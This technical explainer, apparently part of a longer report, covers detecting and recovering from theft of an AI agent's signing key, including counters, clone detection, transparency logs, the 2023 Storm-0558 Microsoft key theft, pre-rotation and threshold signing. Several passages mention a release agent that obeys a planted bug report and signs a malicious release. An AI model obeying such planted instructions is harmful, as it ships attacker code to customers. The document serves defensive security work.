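| Data per recipient in a month | 5 KB | 121 KB | 44 MB |

The false alarm figures in the second-last row are too optimistic. Deochake's simulation wrongly denied 0.15% of logins when 10% of heartbeats were lost, whereas four independent losses in a row would give only 0.01%. Reducing the maximum heartbeat age from 30 seconds to 10 raised the rate of wrong denials to 1.11%, while preparing three heartbeats ahead reduced it to 0.01%. Real outages also last for minutes. A five-minute network failure would go unnoticed with daily reports, but with ten-second reports it would cut off every customer.

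If the January key was in a file, more frequent reports would hardly help reveal the theft, because copying the file doesn't have to change anything a report covers. If the key was in an HSM that has never allowed export, one September record is enough to show that. Hourly records would be more useful for settings that can be changed and then restored, such as the list of accounts that may request signatures.

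Frequent reports are most useful after the firm learns of the theft. If somebody copied the key on 10 August and the firm found out on 1 September, the thief had 22 days before the firm could react, however often it reported. After that, customers might trust the key for up to four more days with daily reports, four more hours with hourly reports, or 40 more seconds with reports every ten seconds. Going from daily to hourly reports therefore shortens this delay far more than going from hourly to every ten seconds.

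Hourly reports are probably enough for weekly releases. An agent that makes payments all day has more reason to use ten-second heartbeats, because a thief can do a lot of damage in four hours. Customers can also follow different schedules. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may act for whom, has the recipient decide whether a credential is recent enough just before relying on it. The maximum age depends partly on the risk of the transaction. A customer could similarly accept a day-old report for a minor update but ask for a new one before installing software on a hospital's servers.

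Customers also receive a release long after the agent signed it, when any attached heartbeat is out of date. The package registry can check the heartbeat at upload, but a customer who downloads the file a week later has to rely on the registry's record of that check.

### When a report doesn't arrive

Attestation reports may stop because the device has broken, the network is down, or the firm has retired the agent. The firm may also have discovered a theft and stopped the reports on purpose, or an attacker may be blocking them. In Deochake's design, a service can't distinguish a network failure from a deliberate revocation.

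The reports normally continue after somebody copies the key, so checking whether any are missing gives only weak evidence of whether the key was stolen.

The customer should still stop accepting new signatures once the last report is too old, because an old report can't show whether the firm has since withdrawn its trust in the key. Several designs take this approach. Ganesan's authenticator revokes an agent's credential if a repeated attestation fails. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) requires separate attestations before an agent may do something like deploy software, and a missing or expired attestation is enough to reject the request.

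Rejecting signatures when the reports stop arriving lets anyone who can block the reports also block the firm's releases, including an urgent security fix. Accepting them is worse if someone has stolen the key, because the thief can then hide a revocation by blocking messages. Waiting does little harm if the update is optional, and for an urgent fix the customer could telephone the firm and confirm the file's hash.

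Suspending trust while reports are missing also makes more sense than ending it permanently, since otherwise every long outage would force the firm to replace its key. The firm can reduce confusion by announcing planned stops and their end dates in advance. When the reports resume, the customer should check whether the device's own history covers the gap. An HSM's "never-extractable" record does, but a key file has no comparable record, so a claim about its custody over the whole month would have to leave out those hours.

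## Detecting a copied key by its use

After the August theft, the firm's reports would have kept arriving on schedule. But a thief usually wants a key to sign something, and a signature the agent didn't make can conflict with what the agent does or with what the firm knows. Looking for such conflicts can limit what a thief does with the key before somebody notices, but it won't reveal a copy that nobody uses.

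### Alarms that are never false

Systems that look for unusual behaviour raise false alarms, so a person has to investigate before anyone revokes a key. Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, asked when software could safely revoke a key by itself. They use the word *trace* for the complete record of events in one possible run of a protocol. A protocol detects theft soundly if, for every trace $tr$ and every key $k$,

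$$\mathrm{detect}(k) \in tr \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{compromise}(k) \in tr$$

Under this definition, the alarm goes off only if someone has stolen the key. An alarm that never goes off also meets the definition, so each protocol comes with a separate proof of what it will detect.

Observers can't tell a theft from an honest run if both leave them with the same stored information, which is also why they can't detect a silent copy. Sound detection therefore requires the thief's actions to leave observers with information that no honest run could produce. A service that checks each signature without storing it can detect a thief only if the thief signs a message that an honest agent would never sign.

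Milner and colleagues prove that there are only three ways for this to happen. The examples here apply them to the release agent.

| What gives the thief away | Example | Who can notice | Can they prove it to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message that no honest run could contain | A signed note reading "I stole this key" | Anyone who knows the protocol | Yes |
| Messages that contradict each other | Two different releases, both numbered 41 | Anyone who sees both | Yes |
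| A signature that its supposed author never made | Release 42, of which the firm has no record | The firm | No |

The firm can't prove that it never signed release 42, because a dishonest firm could also disown a release it regretted. But the firm can detect more than its customers can, because only the firm knows what it has signed. Milner and colleagues therefore advise protocol designers to ensure that the owner of a key sees the important messages signed with it. They also recommend including unpredictable values in messages, tying each message to earlier ones, and spreading messages widely enough for somebody to notice a contradiction.

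### A counter that goes backwards

Numbering the signatures is the simplest way to create contradictions. Suppose the agent puts a counter in every request it signs, and a service accepts a request only if its counter is higher than any the service has already received. A thief copies the key and the counter when the agent and the service are both at 100.

| Who signs | Number in the request | Highest number the service had seen | What the service does |
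|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 101 | 100 | Accepts |
| Thief | 102 | 101 | Accepts |
| Agent | 101 | 102 | Raises the alarm |

The agent doesn't know about the thief's requests, so it uses 101 again. If the agent never repeats a number, the alarm proves that two holders are using the key. (An agent that somebody restores from an old snapshot will also repeat numbers, so the firm has to rule that out first.)

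The alarm doesn't show which holder is genuine. If the agent had signed 101 and 102 first, the thief's 101 would have triggered it, and the service would have received the same three valid signatures with the same numbers. The service should therefore suspend the key for everyone and contact the firm through another channel. If it blocks only whoever sent the last request, it may lock out the agent and keep serving the thief.

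Some thefts never trigger the alarm. If the firm has retired the agent but customers still trust its key, nobody will send the second 101. The thief can also use the key at a service that the agent never uses, where no genuine request will follow. Using one counter for all services doesn't solve this, because each service then receives only some of the numbers and has to accept gaps. Even when the alarm works, it comes after the thief's first two requests have gone through. An agent that signs once a week might take a week to expose them.

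Milner and colleagues have the service keep the count instead. The agent signs a message containing the last nonce it received from the service. The service adds one to its count and returns the new count, signed, with a fresh nonce. If the count has risen by more than one since the agent's last request, someone else has used the agent's key. The agent now detects the misuse, and it can tell which requests were its own.

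They checked this protocol with Tamarin, the automated prover that Focardi and Luccio also used. For any number of agents and sessions, an alarm means somebody has stolen the agent's key, as long as the service's own key is safe. They assumed in the model that an agent never runs two sessions with the same service at once, but a busy payment agent might well do so.

Counting has a weakness if the thief has both keys and controls the network. The thief can make three requests to the service in the agent's name, then intercept the agent's next three and answer them in the service's name. Both sides end up with the same count, as if nothing had happened. To prevent this, both sides can keep a hash chain of all the nonces $n_i$ that they have exchanged:

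$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, n_i)$$

The thief's requests add nonces the agent has never seen to the service's chain, and nobody can remove them. If the thief ever stops intercepting messages, the agent's chain won't match the service's.

### Signature counters in passkeys

Counters of this kind are already widely used. WebAuthn, the web standard for logging in with security keys and passkeys, includes a counter field in each signed login. Firstyear (2021), quoting the standard, writes that a counter that fails to increase may mean that "at least two copies" of the private key exist. Under the standard, each website decides how to respond.

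In practice, websites do very little about a counter mismatch. *Signature counters* (2023), a post on the security blog ImperialViolet, argues that a site should lock the account and investigate, because a thief whose login fails can raise the number and try again. Every site the author had seen check the counter treated a mismatch as a temporary error, and the author had never heard of a counter detecting an attack.

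Yadav and Seamons tested seven popular services by sending a counter value that was too low. Login.gov didn't detect it, Facebook reloaded the page, and the other five displayed a general error message, such as a request to try again. The owner's counter goes up with every attempt, so trying again eventually works. None of the 80 people who saw GitHub's message in a survey thought of an attack, and their explanations included a dirty USB port.

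They also found a way for a thief to avoid the mismatch. After cloning a security key, the thief makes the original sign, say, 50 dummy requests before returning it. The original's counter is now 50 ahead of the website's, so the thief can log in up to 50 times before the owner's next login without causing an error. Requiring the counter to rise by exactly one at each login would expose most such thieves, but not one who logged in exactly 50 times. Anyone who can get signatures from an agent's HSM could try the same trick.

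Many passkeys now have no working counter. Synced passkeys, which W3C (2025) also calls multi-device credentials, are deliberately copied between a person's devices. The W3C standard lets devices without a counter leave the number at zero (Miller, 2026), and synced passkeys always report zero.

A 2025 blog post, *Passkey has a theft detection feature*, calls the technical excuse for this lazy, since Apple and Google already sync passwords within seconds. But if a person logs in on a phone and a laptop before the two have synced, both will send the same counter value, which will look like a theft. An operator with several HSMs that share a key would have the same problem, and would need either one counter for the whole cluster or a separate key for each device.

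### Secrets that change with each use

A thief who steals a counter can use it for as long as they can guess the next number. If the agent instead keeps a secret that changes unpredictably with each use, an old copy soon stops working.

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use this idea to protect conversations. Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues (2020), in *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging*, describe how the two parties replace their shared secret, the root key $rk$, whenever the conversation changes direction. The new sender picks a random number $y$ and sends $g^y$ along with the message. The other party has already sent $g^x$ in the same way, so both can compute $g^{xy}$ and mix it into the old root key with a one-way function:

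$$(rk_i, ck_i) = \mathrm{KDF}(rk_{i-1},\; g^{xy})$$

The second output, $ck_i$, produces the keys for individual messages. A thief who copied one phone has $rk_{i-1}$ and that phone's current random number. After one undisturbed round of messages in each direction, the phone has picked a new random number that the thief doesn't know, and the copy is useless. The new number has to be random because if the phone only hashed its old secret to get the next one, the thief could do the same.

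Cremers and colleagues tested messaging apps by cloning a user's device, letting the two honest parties exchange messages, and then opening the app on the clone. Most of the apps fell far short of the protection that their protocol should give in theory. The researchers suspect that developers chose convenience, because a strict app would block the conversation after a phone lost data or a user restored an old backup. The developers of one popular app confirmed this to them.

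Cremers and colleagues also show that an app that tolerates certain kinds of mismatch can't keep full protection against clones. They propose a compromise that lets the app continue after innocent mismatches but still detects a clone. The proof that it avoids false alarms assumes that messages arrive in order. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (Teng and Rasmussen, 2024) proposes another design, in which the messaging server keeps a fingerprint that changes along with the keys. This exposes an active attacker who once copied every secret on a device, but only if the server is honest.

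For signing keys, Milner and colleagues have a comparable design, which they apply to the identity cards of US defence personnel. A package registry could use it with the release agent:

1. At each upload, the agent creates a one-time key pair and uses the private half to sign a short statement, the commitment. The registry stores the commitment but doesn't get the public half yet.
2. At the next upload, the agent reveals that public half, and the registry checks that it fits the stored commitment.
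3. The agent also signs its next commitment with the old one-time key, which shows that the same holder is continuing.
4. The agent's ordinary signing key signs all of this, so the January public key remains valid.

If the agent has uploaded anything since the theft, the thief's one-time key is out of date and the first attempt to use it raises the alarm. If it hasn't, the thief can upload a release, but the agent's next upload will raise the alarm. With weekly releases, a copy of the agent's secrets therefore works for at most a week, unless the thief keeps stealing new ones. Tamarin confirmed that there are no false alarms and that the detection guarantees hold. As with counters, the limitation is that a customer who gets the file from somewhere other than the registry has no stored commitment to check.

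### Public logs of everything signed

To catch a thief who avoids the places where the agent signs, the firm needs to see every signature that any customer would accept. A transparency log is a public list that anyone can watch for new entries and that its operator can't alter without being caught. Certificate Transparency already provides such logs for website certificates.

The log is a hash tree. Each entry has a hash, the hashes of neighbouring entries combine into a new hash, and so on up to a single hash at the top, the root. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$:

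$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad root_4 = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

The log operator signs the root, which would change if any entry changed. To prove that a release is entry 3, the operator supplies $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, which form an *inclusion proof*. The customer hashes the release to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ and then $h_{12}$, and checks that the result matches the signed root. In a log with a million entries, the proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual hash size.

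A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only added entries since an earlier root. When the log grows from four entries to eight, it supplies the combined hash of the four new ones, and anybody can check that

$$root_8 = H(root_4 \,\|\, h_{5678})$$

The old root is part of the new one, so the first four entries can't have changed. Other sizes need a few more hashes.

Neither proof rules out a *split view*, in which the log operator maintains two trees. Customers see one that includes the thief's release, and the firm sees one that doesn't. Every proof passes because each tree is consistent on its own. But if a customer and the firm ever compare roots, they will have two contradictory signed statements, which they can show to anyone to prove that the operator kept two trees.

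Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw, demands a consistency proof for the next one and then adds its own signature. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, traces this idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol by Syta and colleagues. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, of whom $f$ are dishonest, and customers require signatures from $k$. An honest witness will sign only one of the two trees, so the log can't get enough signatures for both if

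$$2k > n + f$$

With five witnesses and four required signatures, a split view fails even if two witnesses help the log's operator. The witnesses only make sure that the firm sees the same list as its customers. They don't check whether the firm authorised a release.

### Comparing the log with the firm's own records

A log helps only if customers reject signatures that aren't in it. Otherwise the thief can sign a bad release, leave it out of the log and send it to a customer. The customer's software must therefore require an inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures with each release. The thief then has to log the release, where the firm can see it, or the customer's software will reject it. The proof can be sent with the file, so customers can check it offline.

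The firm also has to check the log regularly. If the thief logs a release at 02:00 and the firm next checks at 09:00, customers could install the release during those seven hours. The firm can check automatically every few minutes, and customers can wait a day before installing anything that isn't urgent.

The firm should compare the log with a list of the releases its engineers approved, including the hash of each file, and keep that list somewhere the agent can't write to. Records on the agent's machine are no use if the thief can edit them. Also, an agent that obeyed a planted bug report will list the bad release as its own work, because it did sign it. Comparing the log with the approved list would expose a file planted after approval, but not one the engineers overlooked when they approved the release.

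If the firm finds a release that it never made, it still has no evidence beyond its own claim. For Certificate Transparency, Milner and colleagues suggest that each new entry include a number or hash that depends on the same signer's previous entry, which would work here too. If the thief adds an entry after release 40 and the agent, relying only on its own records, does the same, the log contains two different successors to release 40. Anyone can then see that something is wrong but, as with the counter, they can't tell whose entry is genuine.

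Logs also help customers detect backdated releases, because a thief can't add a release signed in September to the June part of a witnessed log. A customer who first sees "the June release" in September can look up when the log received it.

### Receipts from the service that receives the request

Publishing every signature suits software releases but not an agent's payments or private requests. It also doesn't help an owner who suspects the agent or the company running it, since either could falsify the records used for comparison. Figuera's answer is to have the service that receives a request sign a receipt for it. His protocol, Sello, works as follows:

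1. The agent's access token contains an encryption key belonging to the agent's owner. Whoever issued the token has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a witnessed log.
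4. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

A thief who uses a stolen token at a participating service creates a receipt that only the owner can read. If the owner finds more payments in the log than the agent reported, either somebody else has the token or the agent's report is wrong.

The design is weaker against theft of the key that signs the tokens. A thief could issue a new token containing their own encryption key. The owner couldn't decrypt the resulting receipts and wouldn't know which token to search for. Sello would need a second log, of the tokens, to expose this.

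The overhead is small. A receipt takes up 467 bytes, a service needs about 0.45 milliseconds to create one, and an owner can check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These figures come from a laptop with a simulated log and leave out network delays.

Figuera acknowledges that an inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log but doesn't show that the log has returned every matching receipt. If the log returns only ten of twenty matching receipts, all ten will pass every check. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several logs. A dishonest service can also omit or invent receipts. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

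### The stolen Microsoft key of 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The group had a copy of a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used such keys to sign tokens, which show a mail server that somebody has logged in, so the hackers could sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, it also worked for business and government accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, gives the fullest account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

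The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid extra for a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access. The rule raised alerts in mid-June. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. By then the hackers had been active for about a month, and they took some 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Most other victims had no such log. The Commerce Department couldn't review past activity in its mailboxes because Microsoft hadn't collected the data for customers who didn't pay for it.

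Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or tokens. Ten days later it realised that they were using tokens its own identity system had never issued, signed with a key that was no longer supposed to sign anything. Only a key's owner can recognise this kind of evidence. The rest of the investigation was also easier because, once Microsoft had withdrawn the key, any new signature made with it had to be the hackers' work.

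Microsoft could have made that comparison automatically from the start. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers record each token when they issue it and reject any token without a record, as Google already did where possible. This is a private version of rejecting unlogged signatures. It doesn't work for outside services that accept a provider's tokens, because they can't consult the provider's database. Those services could rely on a public log with inclusion proofs instead, though logging every login would be much more work than logging weekly releases.

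Detecting the misuse didn't reveal how the key had been stolen. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) reported that the key had most probably ended up in a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails), which the hackers had reached through an engineer's account. In March 2024 the company added a correction that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It had no logs showing the theft because it hadn't kept them long enough.

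When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The company suspects a connection with a break-in by the same group in 2021, in which case the copy could have gone unused for nearly two years. The Board recommends keeping logs of all access to signing keys while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. Without such logs, Microsoft couldn't rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

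## Replacing a key and dividing it among holders

When the firm finds out on 1 September that somebody copied its key on 10 August, it has to make a new key and persuade its customers to accept it. They will want evidence that the new key belongs to the same firm. *Continuity of control* means that whoever controls an identity after a change of key also controlled it before, or received it from the party that did.

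Replacing a key only makes sense if the agent's identity can outlast it. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity design for people and long-lived agents, takes this principle from the W3C's decentralised identifiers, which stay the same when their keys change. The agent's software can't serve as the identity, because somebody can install the same agent twice or restore it after a revocation, and a harmless rebuild can change the hash of the intended successor (*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, 2026). Customers therefore need a signed statement that names the new key, and a rule about whose signature counts.

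### A rotation signed by both keys

In a planned rotation, the firm writes a statement $R$ containing the old public key, the new one and the date, and signs it with both keys:

$$\sigma_{\text{old}} = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{old}}, R), \qquad \sigma_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{new}}, R)$$

*Key custody*, Identities AI's guide to its protocol for delegating authority to agents, describes using such a statement when a user moves from a key the company stores to one on the user's own device. Without the old key's signature, any stranger could claim to be the successor. Identities AI says it also requires the new key's signature to prevent replay. That signature also shows that somebody can use the new key, so the firm can't accidentally transfer its identity to a key that nobody has.

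Customers don't all learn of a rotation at once, so designs often accept both the old and new keys for a while. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions before they happen, allows this overlap for up to seven days in a normal rotation. It has a separate emergency procedure for stolen keys, since a thief could keep using the old key during an overlap.

Requiring signatures from both the old and new keys doesn't help once a thief has the old key. On 1 September the firm signs a statement naming key $B$ as its successor, and the thief signs one naming key $T$. Each statement has a valid signature from the January key and another from the key it names. Accepting whichever came first would favour the thief, because the thief has known about the theft for three weeks. A public log could prove the order of the two statements, but not which one came from the firm. To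 settle the dispute, customers need something that the firm fixed before the theft and that the thief didn't copy.

### Committing to the next key in advance

Pre-rotation provides this. It is the central idea of KERI, a system for managing keys without a central authority, which Smith (2019), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, introduced. If the firm had used it from the start, the rotation would have gone like this:

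1. In January the firm generates two key pairs, $A$ and $B$. It publishes the public key $pk_A$ and a hash, $h = H(pk_B)$, and stores the private half of $B$ offline.
2. The agent signs releases with $A$.
3. On 1 September the firm generates a third pair, $C$. It publishes $pk_B$ and the hash of $pk_C$, and signs this with $B$.
4. Customers check that $H(pk_B) = h$. They then accept $B$ and stop accepting $A$.

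The thief has only $A$, and $H(pk_T)$ doesn't match the January hash, so customers reject the thief's statement. The thief can't replace the January hash either, because KERI can derive the identifier from a hash of the first entry in the key history. *NostrAgent* (2026) applies the same check to AI agents, with a default grace period of one hour while news of the new key spreads.

Pre-rotation also helps if somebody computes a signing key from its public key, because the next public key stays hidden until the firm needs it.

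The *KERI specification* (2026) from Trust over IP, the group that now maintains KERI, describes how an operator could recover from a surprise quantum attack this way. The operator reveals the next key once, to authorise the change, and switches all future signing to a safer type of key. By the time an attacker has computed the private key that matches the revealed one, most verifiers should already have recorded the genuine rotation.

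The table compares the two methods.

| What has happened | Who can name a successor if the old and new keys must both sign | Who can name one under pre-rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the signing key | The firm and the thief | The firm |
| The firm lost the signing key | Nobody | The firm |
| A thief copied the signing key and the next key | The firm and the thief | The firm and the thief |
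| The firm lost the next key | The firm, which can make another | Nobody |

The third row describes the serious failure. A KERI verifier keeps the first valid version of an entry it receives, so a thief with the next key can publish a rotation before the firm does. The firm's rotation then looks like the forgery, and Trust over IP warns that the thief may have captured the identity irreversibly.

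KERI offers two main protections. The firm can commit to several next keys and require, say, any two of three to sign a rotation, which also lets it rotate after losing one. It can also make the agent's identity a delegated one, so that rotations count only if the firm's own key history confirms them. A thief with all the agent's keys would then still need the firm's keys to complete a rotation.

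A thief who obtains $B$ long after the firm has replaced it can also mislead new customers by writing a different history that branches off from the genuine one in January. Anyone with a copy of the genuine history will notice the contradiction, but a new customer who sees only the thief's version won't.

Pre-rotation can't help the firm in the example, which published no hash in January. If the firm published one now, signed with the January key, the thief could also publish one signed with that key.

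### Recovering an identity

Some systems rank an identity's keys instead. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025), which most accounts on the AT Protocol social network use, gives each identity up to five rotation keys in order of authority. A higher-ranked key can cancel a change within 72 hours. Everyday signing keys can't change the identity unless the owner also lists them as rotation keys.

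Suppose the thief had copied a low-ranked rotation key and used it to name a successor key on 20 August. The firm could cancel that change until 23 August with a higher-ranked key from its safe. It would only have to notice the public change, which is easier than noticing the theft, but it would be too late if it first looked on 1 September. A longer window would give firms more time to respond, but everyone else would have to wait longer before treating a change as final. Customers also depend on the directory, which could show them the wrong branch of a disputed history. According to AT Protocol, the company hosting an account holds its only rotation key by default, so users who want a higher-ranked key have to add one beforehand.

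The recovery key must not be derived from the stolen key. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built a blockchain agent whose neural-network weights are computed from its private key. The agent could derive a child key from the same secret, but Suzuki points out that a thief could derive it too. Recovery needs fresh randomness to generate the new key and a means of authorising it that the thief doesn't have, such as a commitment made when the agent was created. Suzuki's agent has neither, so after a theft its owner would have to abandon the identity and start another.

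The same applies to a key that the firm has lost. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal for public logs of agents' histories, permits recovery only through an authority that the log recorded before the loss. If an administrator restores the identity some other way, the log must describe the restoration as an administrative decision, which seems right. The firm in the example would probably phone its largest customers and post a notice on its website. The customers might reasonably believe the firm, but they would be relying on the call and the notice rather than on the log.

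A recovery key is also one more key that can take over the identity. It may sit in a safe for years without anyone checking that it is still there or that it works, so a custody statement should cover it too.

### Signatures made between theft and revocation

Suppose the agent published releases on 12, 19 and 26 August, and the thief published one on 20 August. All four have valid signatures, and a public log confirms their dates. If the firm revokes the January key from 1 September, customers will keep trusting the thief's release. If it revokes the key from 10 August, they will reject all four. The firm can then compare the releases with its approved list and sign the three genuine ones again with the new key.

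That remedy works for software because customers can reinstall a file, but it doesn't work for payments. *Agent Control Protocol* concedes that revocation cannot undo a completed action.

The firm may also not know when the theft happened, as Microsoft never did. It should then revoke the key from the last date it has good evidence the key was safe. If the key was in a file that anyone with access could have copied since January, there is no such date, so the firm would have to check and re-sign every release it still wants customers to use. A dishonest firm could claim that the theft happened just before it signed a contract it now regrets. The parties can prevent this by agreeing in advance that the firm is responsible for everything signed with the key before it announces a theft.

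The 1F916 Protocol Project prefers revocations signed by the key being revoked and labels any others as weaker. It hardly matters if a thief signs the revocation, because customers should stop trusting a stolen key anyway.

Revoking a key quickly can hurt the people the revocation is meant to protect. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how an automated workflow that helped sign the company's Mac apps ran a malicious version of Axios, a common programming library, on 31 March. The workflow had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded from the timing and order of events that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but still treated it as stolen. The company hired outside investigators, switched to a new certificate and checked that every app Apple had approved under the old one was genuine.

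OpenAI nevertheless delayed revoking the old certificate until 8 May, because doing so could have stopped users from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it blocked new approvals under that certificate, so Macs would by default refuse a fake app signed with it. It also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. This was a sensible compromise, but it depended on Apple's separate approval step, and a firm whose customers check only a signature has no equivalent.

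Five days after that deadline, OpenAI had to announce another certificate change, and its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) asked Mac users to update again by 12 June. The Record reports that the attack had reached two employees' devices. An operator that expects to run an agent for a long time should practise rotating keys before it has to.

### Forward-secure signatures

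Changing the public key is inconvenient, since every customer has to learn the new one. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) credits Anderson with proposing a way to change only the private half, and Bellare and Miner with formalising it. Time is divided into periods, and at the end of each one the signer computes the next private key and erases the old one:

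$$sk_{i+1} = \mathrm{Update}(sk_i)$$

The Update function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Each signature includes its period number $i$, and customers check it with the same public key in every period.

With monthly periods, a thief who copies the firm's key on 10 August gets $sk_8$ and can compute from it the keys for September and every later month, but not the key for June. The thief can therefore sign a bad release as August's but cannot backdate it to June. A customer who first downloads "the June release" in September can trust its signature, even without a log.

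Forward security doesn't detect the theft or stop the thief signing from August onwards. Customers still have to learn roughly when the theft happened, because a thief who copied the key in May could also forge signatures for June. Forward security also fails if an old key survives in a backup.

Forward security also makes it harder for a signer to disown old signatures. With an ordinary key, a signer can deliberately leak the key and claim that a thief signed an unwelcome document. With a forward-secure key, leaking August's key casts no doubt on a document signed in June. But nobody can verify that the signer erased June's key, so a signer who kept it could leak that one instead.

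Libert, Quisquater and Yung work on a stronger kind, intrusion-resilient signatures, which also protects later periods. One machine signs, and a second, the base, helps with each update. The firm could run the agent in the cloud and keep the base in its office. Thieves can break into both machines any number of times without gaining lasting control, as long as they never have the secrets of both at once. Even if they do, earlier periods remain safe.

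### Keys discarded after one use

An operator can also stop keeping a signing key altogether. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how its developers used Sigstore, a public signing service, for agent cards, the files in which agents describe themselves to other agents:

1. The build pipeline on GitHub obtains a token that identifies the pipeline.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and certifies a new signing key for a few minutes.
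3. The pipeline signs the card, along with a record of the source code and the build process.
4. A public log, Rekor, records the signature and the certificate.
5. The pipeline discards the private key.

Red Hat concludes that this leaves nothing to leak, which is true of the signing key because a copy is worthless once the certificate has expired. But anyone who can run the pipeline can get a new key at any time. Nx's attackers started its publishing pipeline with their own script, and Sigstore would have certified a key for that pipeline just as it does for an ordinary release.

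The customer therefore has to ask who can change the pipeline, who administers the GitHub account, and who controls the keys that GitHub and Fulcio use to sign tokens and certificates. Continuity of control then depends on who has controlled the account over time. This may still be better for a small firm, because GitHub probably guards its keys better than the firm would guard a key file.

Customers also have to reject anything unsigned. Red Hat's software blocks a card with a bad Sigstore signature but accepts a card with none, to avoid breaking older systems. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore bypass the check by removing the signature.

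### Selling or handing over an agent

If the firm sells its release agent to another company, it can sign a rotation to the buyer's key, but it can't prove that it has deleted its own copy of the old key. The buyer should therefore generate a new key that the seller has never had, and customers should reject the old key from the date of the sale.

Under pre-rotation, the buyer must also choose the next key, because a seller who chose it could take the identity back. Trust over IP recommends splitting the signing keys and the next keys between two parties when a company hosts an agent for its owner, and calls this custodial rotation. The company holds the signing keys and runs the agent, while the owner keeps the next keys and can dismiss the company without its cooperation.

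If the key is non-exportable, the seller can hand over the HSM and keep no copy. But the HSM's record would look the same after the sale, so customers might not learn that another company is now responsible for the releases. A rotation statement doesn't necessarily reveal a sale either, since a firm replacing its own key would sign the same kind of statement. The seller and the buyer should announce the change of operator separately, so that customers can decide whether they trust the buyer.

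### Splitting a key among several holders

In the arrangements described so far, anyone who steals one key file can sign as the firm. Threshold signing gives each of several holders a share of the key, and any group of them that meets a set minimum size can sign together. Customers still see one public key and ordinary signatures.

The usual way to split a key, which Shamir devised, can be shown with small numbers. All arithmetic here is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The secret is 5, and the line $5 + 3x$ passes through it at $x = 0$. Three holders get the line's values at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. Holders 1 and 2, with shares $y_1$ and $y_2$, would compute

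$$2y_1 - y_2 = 2 \cdot 8 - 0 = 16 \equiv 5 \pmod{11}$$

One share reveals nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line that fits it.

The holders can sign without ever recovering the secret. They can use Schnorr's formula, $s = k + c \cdot sk$, with a hash that includes the message as the challenge $c$. Holders 1 and 2 pick their own random numbers, $k_1$ and $k_2$, and each computes part of the answer:

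$$s_1 = k_1 + 2c\,y_1, \qquad s_2 = k_2 - c\,y_2$$

With $c = 3$, $k_1 = 4$ and $k_2 = 9$, the parts are 8 and 9, which add up to 6 modulo 11. A single signer with the secret 5 and the random number $4 + 9$ would get the same result. Real schemes use very large numbers and add steps to catch holders who cheat.

Splitting the key protects against theft from one holder, but it doesn't ensure that the holders sign only what the firm wants signed. If every holder automatically signs whatever the agent submits, an attack using a planted bug report works as well as before. If outside holders examine the requests, they can also refuse them, so the firm's key is encumbered. Splitting the January key in September would not help, because the thief already has all of it. The holders should jointly generate a new key, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

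### Refreshing the shares

Over a long run, a thief might steal one share in March and another in October. Holders can guard against this by replacing their shares regularly while keeping the secret. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) credits Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung with a method based on Shamir's scheme. The holders add a random line that is zero at $x = 0$, which changes the shares but not the secret. Adding $4x$ to the example gives:

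| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Holders 1 and 2 can still recover the secret, because $2 \cdot 1 - 8 = -6 \equiv 5$. A thief who combines the old first share with the new second share gets $2 \cdot 8 - 8 = 8$ instead of 5. The public key doesn't change, so customers don't need to do anything.

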